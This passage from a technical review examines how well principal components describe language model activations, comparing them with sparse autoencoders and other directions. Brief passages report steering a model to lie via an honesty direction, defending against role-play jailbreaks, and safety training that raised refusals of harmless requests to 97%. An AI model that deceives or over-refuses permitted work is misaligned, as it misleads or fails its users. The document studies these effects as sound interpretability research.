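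If each count activates neighbouring features in a hill-shaped pattern, and the pattern has the same shape for every count, the dot product between two counts depends only on how far apart they are. PCA would then describe the curve with waves that run along its whole length, each mixing all the local features. Gurnee and colleagues treat the curve as the underlying object and the SAE features as a way of cutting it into pieces, so the local features are not necessarily the true ones.

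Vision researchers faced the same choice between waves and local pieces decades ago. In a photograph, the correlation between two pixels depends mostly on how far apart they are, so PCA on small patches gives wave patterns that fill the whole patch. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties*, looked for a dictionary that describes each patch with only a few active elements. They got short edges, which are common in photographs, unlike waves that fill the frame. Each edge had its own position and angle, much like the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to.

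As a control, one can generate random noise with the same covariance as the photographs. PCA returns the same waves from this noise even though it contains no objects, whereas sparse coding has no edges to find. The waves therefore reflect only how correlation falls with distance. For a language model, the equivalent control is to draw Gaussian vectors with the covariance of its activations. PCA would return the same components from these vectors, so any evidence that the components are concepts has to come from a property of the activations that the vectors lack.

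### Oscillations that are not there

Waves can also appear without a ring or a repeating process. One example is a random walk in a space with very many dimensions, where every step goes in a new random direction. With the mean position subtracted, the walk's score on PC1 follows half a cosine wave from start to end, cos(πt) for t from 0 to 1. Its score on PC2 follows a full wave, cos(2πt). The first three components account for about 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance. Since cos(2πt) = 2cos²(πt) − 1, plotting PC2 against PC1 gives a parabola, often called a horseshoe. The walk never turned round and came back, although the plot makes it look as if it did.

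Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved this result in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* and found similar curves in the weights of networks during training. In neuroscience, Shinn (2023) traced such waves to two very common properties of data, smoothness and small shifts in time or space, in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*. Standard cross-validation does not detect these waves, because new data with the same smoothness produce them too.

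The same could easily happen with text. If the topic of a long document drifts slowly, the scores on PC1 may rise from the first page to the last, and the scores on PC2 may be high at both ends and low in the middle. Any drift produces these shapes, so finding them again in the components of a second document would not confirm that PC1 represents "late in the text" or that PC2 represents "introduction or conclusion". A better check is to compute the second document's scores along the directions found in the first. A real signal for position should give the same pattern again, whereas the topic of another document will usually drift in a different direction.

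For an ordered set such as the months, shuffling the labels is too weak a control, because a drift from January to December would also match the calendar much better than shuffled labels do. A simulated twelve-step drift, with neighbours as similar as they are in the real data, is more informative. It produces a horseshoe with January and December far apart, whereas in a real ring they are neighbours. This can be checked without PCA, using the distances between the original activations. Showing that the model uses the ring still requires an intervention.

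## Principal components tested against other directions

Several research groups have run the same tests on principal components and other directions, and SAE features have usually done better than principal components. Some of these results point to a real weakness of PCA. Others come from tests designed for sparse features, or from measures on which partly random directions also do well.

### Scores for descriptions

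Cunningham and colleagues made an early comparison on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, which has six layers. They scored 150 directions from each of five methods: an SAE, PCA, ICA, the plain coordinate axes and random directions. They fitted PCA on as many activations as they used to train the SAE, but fitted ICA on only about 4 million because it converges more slowly.

The scores come from the automated method of Bills and colleagues, which compares predicted activations with true ones. GPT-4 described each direction from five of the passages that activated it most, and GPT-3.5 used that description to predict activations on ten others, five that also activated it strongly and five chosen at random.

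In the early layers, SAE features scored far higher than those from the other methods. ICA came second overall and matched the SAE in the next-to-last layer, and in the last layer the SAE had hardly any advantage over the other methods. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that late features may be easier to explain by their effect on the next token than by the text that activates them, which was all GPT-4 was given.

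The SAE has more directions than the activations have dimensions, but smaller SAEs, with fewer directions than dimensions, had similar scores. Like PCA, these smaller SAEs cannot give every feature in superposition its own direction, so the penalty on nonzero values seems to matter more than the size of the dictionary. Among the SAE features, variance had almost no correlation with the score (0.02), which counts against ranking directions by variance, as PCA does. Kurtosis had a slightly stronger correlation (the paper gives both 0.15 and 0.24).

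An average over many components can hide a few interpretable ones. In preliminary experiments on an MLP layer of Pythia-70M, roughly the first 30 of 2,048 principal components were highly interpretable, and the rest were no more interpretable than single neurons. The argument from superposition predicts much the same pattern. In a later version of their paper, Dey and colleagues, whose test with striped filters favoured ICA, found principal components more interpretable than neurons in the image classifier AlexNet. They did not include SAEs in that comparison.

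*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for SAEs, includes PCA as a baseline and compares it with much larger SAEs. The researchers fitted PCA on 200 million activations and treated every component as a feature, which gives 2,304 features for Gemma 2 2B. In the description test, GPT-4o mini read a feature's description and 14 passages, and had to pick the passages that activate the feature. Four passages came from the feature's active examples and ten were random. Google's SAEs for Gemma 2 scored significantly higher than principal components, MLP neurons and the coordinates of the residual stream.

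### Is the scoring fair to dense components?

These scoring methods suit features that are usually zero and otherwise positive, whereas a principal component is almost never exactly zero and can be positive or negative. In their appendix, Cunningham and colleagues describe a PCA direction as active on everything to one side of a plane through the origin, which leaves out the other side. If a component is positive on French text and negative on computer code, GPT-4 would be shown only the French passages. Its description could be accurate and still miss half of what the component tracks. Scoring the positive and negative sides as separate features would fix this.

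Density also lowers the score. Suppose a direction has a value of 10 on the 1% of tokens that mention a ship and 0 on all others, and other features add Gaussian noise with variance 1. The description "mentions of ships" is exactly right, but its predictions correlate with the true values at only 0.70, because half of the variance is noise. If we apply a threshold, as an SAE feature does, and set every value below 5 to zero, the correlation rises to 0.99, although neither the direction nor the description has changed.

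Cunningham and colleagues tested whether this explains their result. They limited the number of principal components active on each token to the average number of active features in an SAE, and did the same for ICA. This closed only a small part of the gap, so the SAE's directions seem easier to describe than PCA's, at least in this small model and by this measure.

The test with 14 passages has a related problem. In a passage of 128 tokens, a component that is positive on half of all tokens will almost certainly be positive somewhere, so calling the passage "active" means little without a well-chosen threshold. A more natural test for a dense component would give the judge a description of both ends and ask which of two passages has the higher score. Guessing would then be right half the time for both sparse and dense directions.

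Karvonen and colleagues also found that SAEs can get high description scores even on an untrained model. They trained SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a copy of it with random weights, and the SAEs from the random copy scored only slightly lower. Both did much better than the coordinates of the residual stream. Even an untrained model gives each token its own vector, so an SAE can presumably find features for individual tokens, which are easy to describe. PCA lacks this advantage because its components spread over many tokens. On most of the other tests in this comparison, the SAEs from the trained model were clearly better than those from the random copy.

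### Reconstruction with 64 coefficients

SAEs also reconstruct activations better than PCA when both use the same number of coefficients. Delisle and Tan measured this at the middle layer of nine models, counting only the variance outside PC1 because massive activations would otherwise dominate the result. Fixed PCA used the same 64 components, PC2 to PC65, for every token. Adaptive PCA used the 64 components with the largest squared scores on each token. The SAE used 64 features per token from a dictionary with four times as many directions as the activations have dimensions. Delisle and Tan fitted PCA on a million activations and tested all three methods on the same 100,000 activations from the SAE's training data.

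| Model | Dimensions | FVU, fixed PCA | FVU, adaptive PCA | FVU, SAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| GPT-2 | 768 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3,584 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.28 |

The comparison slightly favours PCA, because the SAE also has to use some of its 64 features to reconstruct PC1. When Delisle and Tan trained the SAE with PC1 removed, its FVU on Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 0.32 to 0.21.

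These results are consistent with the Karhunen–Loève theorem, which covers only fixed sets of directions. For Llama, no other fixed set of 64 directions can do better than 0.69, apart from sampling error. That limit doesn't apply to the SAE, which selects 64 directions for each token from a dictionary of 16,384, or to adaptive PCA, which also selects directions for each token.

The adaptive PCA results split the SAE's advantage into two parts. On Llama, choosing the components separately for each token reduces the FVU from 0.69 to 0.59, and replacing the components with the SAE's dictionary reduces it further to 0.25. Most of the gain therefore comes from the dictionary. Activations are much closer to sums of a few dictionary directions than to sums of a few principal components, as we would expect if each activation combines a few of many overlapping features.

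The SAE also has to record which 64 features it used, which takes about 600 bits per token for Llama. Adaptive PCA needs about 470 bits to record which of the 4,095 components it used, and another 64 for the signs of the scores, which SAE features don't need. The difference is too small to explain the gap between 0.59 and 0.25. Fixed PCA doesn't have to record a choice, so it could use the 600 bits for 75 more components at 8 bits per score. The first 64 components explain 31% of the variance, and each later one explains less than their average, so another 75 could add at most 36%. The FVU would still be at least 0.33.

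An SAE can reconstruct activations better than PCA while missing nearly all the true features, so better reconstruction does not prove that it has found a model's features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and added up about 20 of them for each activation. They then trained four types of SAE, each with the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of these found only 3 of the 3,200. With so many random directions, the variance is spread almost evenly across the principal components, so the best 20 could explain no more than about 28% of it.

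The fourth type, Top-K, recovered 99.9% of the features in this setting. Delisle and Tan used Top-K, which makes their result somewhat more reassuring. But when Korznikov and colleagues made some features much more common than others, as they are in real text, Top-K recovered only 43%, and the other types recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

### Recognising labelled concepts

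Researchers can use labelled examples to test directions without relying on written descriptions. Karvonen and colleagues used 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a person's profession, the language of a document or the sentiment of a review. For each task, they picked the directions whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a classifier on only those directions. The SAEs' advantage over PCA grew substantially as the number of directions increased from one to five.

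SAEs have an advantage on such tasks because they offer more candidates. The largest SAEs in this comparison had about 65,000 features, or 28 for every principal component of Gemma 2 2B, so at least one feature is more likely to fit a given concept, even by chance. This may not matter to someone who only wants to find a concept, but it makes the result weaker evidence that a typical SAE feature is better than a typical component.

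In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested recognition and steering at two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They took 500 concepts per layer from a public list of SAE feature labels. The training data for each concept included 72 passages that contained it, written by a language model, and 72 that did not. In this study, "PCA" means the first principal component of the activations on the 72 passages with the concept.

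AUROC measures recognition as the probability that a passage with the concept gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. For steering, the researchers added the direction to the model's activations while it answered a question. A language model then gave the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluently it read. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these ratings.

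| Method | Recognition (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training passages | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Difference between the two groups' means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Asking a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |

PCA scored lower than the SAE on both measures, but a simple difference of means beat both methods. The SAE did much better on recognition when the researchers chose its feature using the training passages instead of the feature's label. They considered only the first principal component, so PCA had no comparable chance to improve. The concepts also came from the SAE's own labels, which should have helped the SAE.

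Much of PCA's weak result comes from how Wu and colleagues fitted it, using only passages that contain the concept. If all 72 passages mention the Golden Gate Bridge, the concept shifts their mean, and PCA subtracts the mean before it looks for directions, leaving only the differences between passages. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference when they also included passages without the concept. In that case, as in the earlier example with code and prose, PC1 will follow the concept only if the difference between the two groups adds more variance than anything else that varies between passages, such as topic or style. The component's arbitrary sign can also lower the AUROC. If a passage's score is the average over its tokens, using the wrong sign turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2.

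Most concepts are rare in real text. Wu and colleagues simulated this by adding 3,600 passages without the concept, so that only about 1% of passages contained it. They measured the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the passages that contain the concept and flags few others. PCA's F1 fell to between 0.04 and 0.16, depending on the model and layer, and the SAE's fell to between 0.24 and 0.32. On the balanced sets, PCA had scored 0.70 to 0.77, at most 0.10 above the 0.67 that a method would get by labeling every passage positive.

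### Changing one thing at a time

Interventions avoid the problem of one-sided scoring, because patching a component can raise or lower its score. Cunningham and colleagues compared PCA with SAEs on the sentences in which Alice gives Bob a snack, using a middle layer of Pythia-410M. For each method, a search algorithm ranked the directions by how much patching them moved the model's predictions toward those for the version with Vanessa. The SAE needed fewer directions than PCA to get equally close, and it changed the activations less in total. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage.

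PCA has an advantage over SAEs when all of its components are patched, because this replaces the whole activation and makes the model's predictions match the target exactly. An SAE leaves part of the activation unexplained, and Cunningham and colleagues found that patching with sparser SAEs left the predictions further from the target. When they replaced the activations at one layer of Pythia-70M with an SAE's reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40.

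A more demanding test is to change one fact about something without changing the others. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the *RAVEL* dataset for this test, with questions about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For example, they replace the part of the "Paris" activation that lies along a few chosen directions with the same part of the "Tokyo" activation. If these directions represent only the continent, the model should now place Paris in Asia but still answer that people there speak French. The score is the average of how often the target fact changes as intended and how often the other facts stay the same.

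Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B at the last token of each name. They fitted PCA on the activations for the training questions of each category, and trained an SAE with 16,384 features on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences per category. For both methods, they then used a classifier with a sparsity penalty to select the directions that best predicted each fact. The table gives the score at the best layer, on names or question templates not in the training data.

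| Method | New names | New templates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swapping the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Subspace trained to change the target fact | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Subspace trained also to preserve the other facts | 60.1 | 65.6 |

PCA did no better than swapping everything, so its components failed to separate the facts. The SAE scored below 50, which is what leaving the activation unchanged would score if the model had answered every question correctly to begin with. Leaving it unchanged would never change the target fact but would always preserve the others.

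Like PCA, the trained subspace methods use perpendicular axes and have no more axes than dimensions. They separated the facts much better, though, and the best of them needed only about 4% of the dimensions. PCA therefore did badly on this task because it chose the wrong perpendicular axes, not just because it was limited to perpendicular ones. The trained methods were expected to do better because, unlike PCA, they learned from examples of the desired answers.

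Even the best method could not fully separate some facts, such as a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. A low score can therefore result from how the model stores the facts, not only from a poor choice of directions.

### Partly random autoencoders

The case against PCA rests largely on comparisons with SAEs, so it matters how much SAE scores depend on the directions they learn. Besides their tests on artificial data, Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with three kinds that they had deliberately handicapped:

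- a frozen decoder, in which the dictionary directions stay at their random starting values and only the encoder learns
- a frozen encoder, in which the directions for reading the activation stay random, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and the dictionary
- a soft-frozen decoder, in which the dictionary directions can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

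They trained all of these on 500 million tokens. Each SAE for Gemma 2 2B had 73,728 features. The following results are for one common type of SAE, with 160 features active per token.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Description score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising concepts from few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact and not others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

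If largely random directions can reach a description score of 0.87, a high score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the concepts the model uses. PCA's lower scores in such tests are likewise weaker evidence against it. High scores may come mainly from having a very large number of sparse features to choose from, which PCA cannot provide, whichever directions it finds.

A partly random SAE can still learn a lot. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can move by 37 degrees. It can then have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting one, which is more than enough to pick up a real feature. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn when each feature should be active, and the description score depends only on that. Cunningham and colleagues' random directions had no trained encoder, and they scored well below the SAE in the early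 layers. These results suggest that a feature's pattern of activity affects the description score more than the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

This suggests a better control for PCA, which is to train an SAE's sparse encoder while keeping its decoder directions fixed to the principal components and their negatives. If this SAE performed about as well as one with random directions, PCA's earlier poor results would mostly be due to its dense component scores. If it performed much worse, they would be due to the components themselves.

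### Which directions come back

Principal components recur more reliably than SAE features because PCA has no random starting point. Paulo and Belrose (2025), as summarised by Delisle and Tan, found that only 30% of SAE features in Llama 3 8B recurred when they trained a second SAE on the same data. In Delisle and Tan's own experiments, 44% to 68% of features recurred. SAEs that penalise the size of the feature values, and not just their number, were more stable, with up to 84% recurring.

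These figures depend on a lenient standard. Delisle and Tan count a feature as recurring if the other SAE has a direction whose cosine similarity with it is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 46 degrees. That is much closer than random directions in thousands of dimensions would typically be, but about half of the feature's squared length can still lie along other directions.

PCA gives the same components every time it is run on the same data, so a fairer test of stability would fit PCA and SAEs on different samples of text. Many of PCA's lower-ranked components would then change from sample to sample, because their eigenvalues are nearly equal. Its leading components would probably still recur more reliably than most SAE features, if the samples contained similar kinds of text.

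According to Delisle and Tan's summary, Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the subspaces spanned by groups of SAE features largely recur even when the individual features don't. The features that do recur carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Similarly, principal components with nearly equal eigenvalues span a stable subspace, but their individual axes are unstable. An unstable SAE feature is a poor candidate for a concept, but stability doesn't show that a direction represents a single concept, since a stable principal component can still be a mixture.

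## Components computed from chosen prompts

Most of the tests above used PCA on broad samples of text. Researchers often get much more interpretable components by writing prompts that differ mainly in one property, such as honesty or sentiment, and running PCA on the resulting activations. PC1 then usually tracks that property.

### How the choice of inputs moves PC1

Suppose a property shifts activations by +3 or −3 along the direction c = (1, 0), and something else, such as topic, adds a variance of 1 along b = (0.6, 0.8). If half the prompts have the +3 shift and half have the −3 shift, the property's variance is 9. In general text, most tokens may lack the property. If only one token in 90 has it, its variance falls to 9/90 = 0.1, although the model represents it in the same way.

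If v is the variance of the property, the covariance matrix is v ccᵀ + bbᵀ. As v falls, PC1 turns from the direction of c toward that of b.

| Share of inputs with the property | Variance v | Angle between PC1 and c | Angle between PC1 and b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 9 | 3° | 50° |
| 44% | 4 | 7° | 46° |
| 11% | 1 | 27° | 27° |
| 1.1% | 0.1 | 50° | 3° |

PC1 is almost exactly the direction of the property when computed from the chosen prompts, but almost exactly the direction of the topic when computed from general text. In general text, PC2 is 40 degrees from c.

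The property has to vary within the sample for this to work, unlike in the AXBENCH tests, where every passage contained the concept.

### Subtracting one prompt from another

Pairing the prompts can help even more. Suppose the topic has a variance of 25, which would outrank the property's variance of 9. If each topic has two prompts, one with the property at +3 and one with it at −3, subtracting one activation from the other cancels the topic and leaves the property at +6 or −6, a variance of 36. If the remaining variation is independent between the two prompts and has variance 1 in each, it has variance 2 in the difference, so the property has 18 times the variance of the background.

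The order of subtraction has to alternate. If an analyst always subtracts the −3 prompt from the +3 prompt, every difference contains the same +6, and PCA removes that +6 when it subtracts the mean.

Taking differences between the activations of randomly paired prompts does not change the principal components. If single activations have covariance C, the difference between two independent draws has covariance 2C, which has the same eigenvectors.

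### Representation engineering

In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues turned this idea into a general method for finding directions for concepts such as honesty, morality and risk. They put each text into a template that prompts the model to consider, say, the amount of truthfulness in an answer. The template ends just before the model would state the amount. They take the activation at the last token, subtract activations in pairs, and use PC1 of the differences as the direction for the concept. Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough. A later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), calls the method foundational.

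By default they use no labels and often pair the texts at random, which they found satisfactory. Random pairing leaves the components essentially unchanged, so the template and the choice of texts must largely determine them. One of their comparisons supports this, since accuracy fell sharply without the template when they looked for a direction for how pleasant a scenario is.

They also tested a truthfulness direction on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions. They used PC1 to score the answers to each question and chose the one with the highest score. The table compares this method with two that use the model's output, for three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat. The range for PC1 covers results from three sets of example prompts.

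| Model size | Most probable answer | Model rates each answer in words | PC1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | 31% | 32% | 55–59% |
| 13B | 36% | 50% | 50–54% |
| 70B | 30% | 59% | 66–70% |

Zou and colleagues interpret the gap between the first column and the last as dishonesty, meaning that the model sometimes gives a wrong answer while representing the right one internally. The middle column is a fairer baseline, because it also comes from asking the model about truthfulness. Against it, PC1 is far ahead for the smallest model, about level for the middle-sized one and 7 to 11 points ahead for the largest. The method still used a few labelled examples to choose the layer and the sign of the component.

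The honesty prompts combined true statements with an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person. The first principal component (PC1) distinguished the two instructions on held-out examples with over 90% accuracy. In demonstrations, adding PC1 to the activations made the model tell the truth, and subtracting it made the model lie. The effect on TruthfulQA was modest: adding a PC1 for truthful answering raised accuracy from 31.0% to 34.1% for the 7B model and from 35.9% to 42.4% for the 13B model.

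### Sentiment

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) compared PCA with other ways of finding a single direction for sentiment. Their prompts were templated movie reviews whose adjective and verb were either both positive or both negative. They ran PCA on the activations at the adjectives. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, PC1 had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the difference between the mean activations at positive and negative adjectives.

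They then used each direction to classify tokens in ordinary web text, and patched it in Pythia-1.4B to see how far the output moved toward the opposite sentiment. The patching tests used both the template reviews and real ones.

| Direction | Cosine with PC1 | Web tokens classified correctly | Shift, template reviews | Shift, real reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PC1 | 1.00 | 81% | 62.7% | 17.8% |
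| Difference of means | 0.95 | 80% | 73.9% | 27.5% |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 89% | 71.1% | 30.8% |
| Direction trained on the effect of patching | 0.80 | 86% | 109.8% | 47.0% |
| Random | 0.01 | – | 0.4% | 0.1% |

PC1's 81% on web text is a good result for a direction computed from a few dozen adjectives in one sentence frame. However, the test covered only tokens in the top and bottom 0.1% of scores, which makes the result less impressive. The patching results show that the model uses something along PC1, but PC1 had the smallest effect of all the fitted directions in the table. On real reviews, it reversed the output in only 12% of cases, compared with 54% for the trained direction.

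### Personas

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied PCA to a much more varied set of prompts. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and answer the same 240 questions in each role. Another model judged whether each answer was fully or only somewhat in character. They then averaged the activations for each character at each degree of role-play, which gave 377 to 463 vectors per model. PCA needed only 4 to 19 components to explain 70% of the variance in these vectors.

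Characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end of PC1, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. The researchers then measured where the model's ordinary behaviour, as a helpful assistant without a role, fell on a scale from 0 to 1 across all the characters. It was 0.03 from one end of PC1, but at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine components. PC1 therefore seems to measure how close the model is to its ordinary behaviour.

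This result is more convincing than a label chosen after reading a list, because the PCA did not include the assistant's own vector. But the sample contained the contrast in another form. At least 100 characters in each model contributed two vectors, one for full role-play and one for answers in which the model still identified itself as an AI. A list of only professions might well have given a different PC1.

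PC1 was also the most consistent component across models. The characters' positions on it correlated at more than 0.92 between every pair of models. For PC2, the correlation was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between either of them and Gemma. For PC3, it was 0.56 between Qwen and Llama and near zero between either of them and Gemma. Lu and colleagues also found the later components harder to describe.

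For their interventions, the researchers mainly used the assistant's average activation minus the characters' average activation. This mean difference had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with PC1 at the middle layer of each model. Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to claim a human name or life story. Preventing activations from moving too far from the assistant end reduced harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on standard benchmarks. PC1 worked about as well as the mean difference, but the researchers recommend the mean difference because PC1 may not be the assistant axis in another model.

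Together, these components also account for 19% to 34% of the activation variance in the models' answers to ordinary chat messages. This doesn't show that they represent personas in those answers, because high-variance directions can overlap for other reasons.

*Under Pressure* (2026) reports a much smaller study of this kind on the emotional framing of prompts. PC1 of seven framing directions explained 59.5% of their variance and had a cosine similarity of 0.951 with the difference between framings labelled by hand as negative and positive. This close agreement is weak evidence because there were only seven vectors, and five of them were also used to compute the labelled difference.

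### Narrow tasks and pooled layers

The inputs can also be narrow because they all come from one artificial task. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, gave language models sequences from hidden Markov models. In a hidden Markov model, a hidden state changes at random and produces a visible symbol at each step. The best way to predict the next symbol is to track the probability of each hidden state, given the symbols so far.

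The researchers reduced each activation of Qwen-3-1.7B from 2,048 dimensions to its top components, then trained a linear readout of these probabilities on those components. For a process with three hidden states, nine components were enough for a good fit on held-out sequences in the early and late layers. With 243 components, the fit was nearly perfect from the second layer onward.

Dai and colleagues then ran the model on one sequence while replacing its top eight components with those from another. At later layers, this moved the prediction towards the one appropriate to the second sequence. At the first three layers, it failed for one type of process, although the readout was already accurate there. Swapping the entire activation also failed, probably because later layers can still get the information from other tokens. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the readout was accurate but no swap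 worked at any layer. Dai and colleagues had restricted the readout to the top components to find features the model uses, but these failures show that high variance doesn't ensure that the model uses a feature. The successful swaps are good evidence about the subspace, but they didn't require interpreting its individual components.

The choice of layers can determine PC1, just as the choice of prompts can. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran a single PCA on the last-token activations from all layers of a model. The paper also describes joining all the layers of a prompt into one long vector, but its plots show one point per layer. The points formed smooth curves in order of depth, which would be expected whatever the prompts were about, because activations grow with depth. In one of the models, their average length rose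 from 9 to 942, so the last layers dominate the covariance.

When Liu and colleagues removed the question marks from 450 prompts, the new PC1 scores correlated at above 0.98 with the originals, so PC1 was stable in this respect. They also compared the third component across models trained on increasing amounts of safety data. Its cosine similarity with the corresponding component of a model trained without such data fell to 0.75, while the share of harmless requests that the model refused rose from 63% to 97%. They interpret the lower similarity as structural damage. It could also mean that the third and fourth components had similar variances and mixed. Comparing whole subspaces would help distinguish these explanations.

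### The component follows whatever varies most

PCA has no information about which property the experimenter meant to study. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the prompts also vary in some other way. They examined methods for discovering a model's knowledge without labelled answers, including one that uses PCA.

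For each movie review, one prompt stated that the review was positive and another that it was negative. Subtracting the average activations for each kind of prompt removed the general effect of the words "positive" and "negative". PCA was then run on the differences in activations within each pair. PC1 should separate reviews for which "positive" is true from those for which "negative" is true. With ordinary prompts, it did so with high accuracy in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

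Then they added "Banana" to the end of half of the pairs, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. PC1 now separated "Banana" from "Shed", and its accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. They got a similar result with a more natural distraction, a sentence giving the opinion of someone called Alice. PC1 then separated the pairs by Alice's opinion instead of by the review.

The distractions survived the subtraction, even though both prompts in a pair contained the same one, because subtraction cancels only effects that don't depend on the label. Suppose one part of the activation is +1 when the label agrees with the review and −1 when it doesn't, and a perpendicular part is +2 when the label agrees with Alice and −2 when it doesn't. Switching the label reverses both signs, so the difference within a pair is ±2 along the first direction and ±4 along the second. The variances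 are then 4 and 16, and PC1 follows Alice. Farquhar and colleagues note that PC1 might not represent her opinion, but only whether the same word occurs twice.

PCA did better in a subtler version. In a task about the topic of a text, the prompt explained that Alice always gives the wrong answer for companies because she dislikes capitalism, but it did not state her answer for the text being classified. PCA still classified most company texts correctly, whereas contrast-consistent search, a method designed to find knowledge, matched the answers Alice would give in almost half of its runs. A plot of the top three principal components still showed separate clusters for companies and other topics, so the distraction was present but not large enough to dominate PC1.

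On TruthfulQA, PCA was noticeably more accurate when the prompt included an instruction to interpret questions literally. If PC1 simply represented the model's knowledge, this instruction should have made little difference.

In these experiments, a logistic regression trained with the correct answers as labels worked well throughout. But a truth direction would be most valuable for questions to which nobody knows the answer, and those questions have no labels. Farquhar and colleagues expect better methods to face the same difficulty, because it is useful for a language model to represent what many different people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs can be mistaken for knowledge.

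### PC1 and the difference of means

If labels are available, the obvious alternative is to subtract one group's average activation from the other's. Lu and colleagues cite Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of true and false statements, for this approach.

Let δ be the difference between the two means, p the share of prompts in the first group, and W the average covariance within the groups. The total covariance is then

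C = W + p(1 − p) δδᵀ

Multiplying C by δ gives a multiple of δ only if multiplying W by δ does. PC1 therefore points exactly along δ under two conditions:

- δ is an eigenvector of W, so variation within the groups does not tilt PC1 away from it
- the total variance along δ is larger than along any perpendicular direction.

Both hold if the variation within the groups is the same in every direction. Otherwise, PC1 approaches the direction of δ as the groups move apart. Groups of equal size help, because p(1 − p) is largest at one half. In the first row of the table at the start of this section, c is the direction of δ, and the topic tilts PC1 3 degrees away from it.

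Labels also help when there are few prompts. Suppose the property has variance v, the background has variance 1 in each of d dimensions, there are n prompts, and g = d/n. Random matrix theory gives the approximate squared cosine between the estimated and true directions. For a difference of means with equal groups, it is v/(v + g). For PC1, it is (1 − g/v²)/(1 + g/v), or about zero if g exceeds v². With v = 9, 5,120 dimensions and 128 prompts, the cosines are 0.43 for the difference of means and 0.30 for PC1. With 60 prompts, PC1 would be close to a random direction. PCA does better on real activations because their background variance is concentrated in far fewer dimensions. With 100 background dimensions and 128 prompts, PC1's cosine would be 0.95.

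Zou and colleagues saw some of this instability. A few of their runs were much less accurate than average. They attributed this to small samples of prompts that happened to share some superficial feature, which PC1 then captured.

They also compared several methods for finding a direction that represents how pleasant a scenario is. The direction from logistic regression was the most accurate at recognising pleasantness, but moving activations along it hardly changed the model's output. The direction from PCA did well at recognising pleasantness, at steering the model and at lowering accuracy when removed. The difference of means did best overall.

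So PCA is seldom the better tool once labels exist, but it can show that the labelled property is one of the main ways in which the activations differ on those prompts. It shows this when PC1, which is computed without the labels, matches the direction computed from them. A difference of means can't show this on its own, because any two groups have one, even when the labels are random.

Neither PCA nor the difference of means can separate two properties that always change together. If the chosen property shifts activations by ±3 along one direction, and the wording always changes with it and shifts them by ±4 along a perpendicular direction, PC1 and the difference of means both lie 53 degrees from the property's direction. This is a risk with the honesty prompts, because each contained either "honest" or "dishonest".

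### What these axes establish

A component computed from chosen prompts gets its meaning mostly from the experimenter, who decides what varies across the prompts. PCA then finds the direction in which the model's activations change with that property. This is a real finding about the model, because PCA would not find the direction if the model represented the property too weakly or not at all. But it is not evidence that principal components in general are features, since different prompts would have produced a different PC1 from the same layer.

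PC1 computed from chosen prompts often passes the test of prediction, including on new examples and sometimes on quite different text. It also passes a basic version of the test of intervention, although other directions usually have larger effects. It recurs well when researchers keep the same design and use enough prompts, but Farquhar and colleagues showed that changing the design can easily produce a different PC1.

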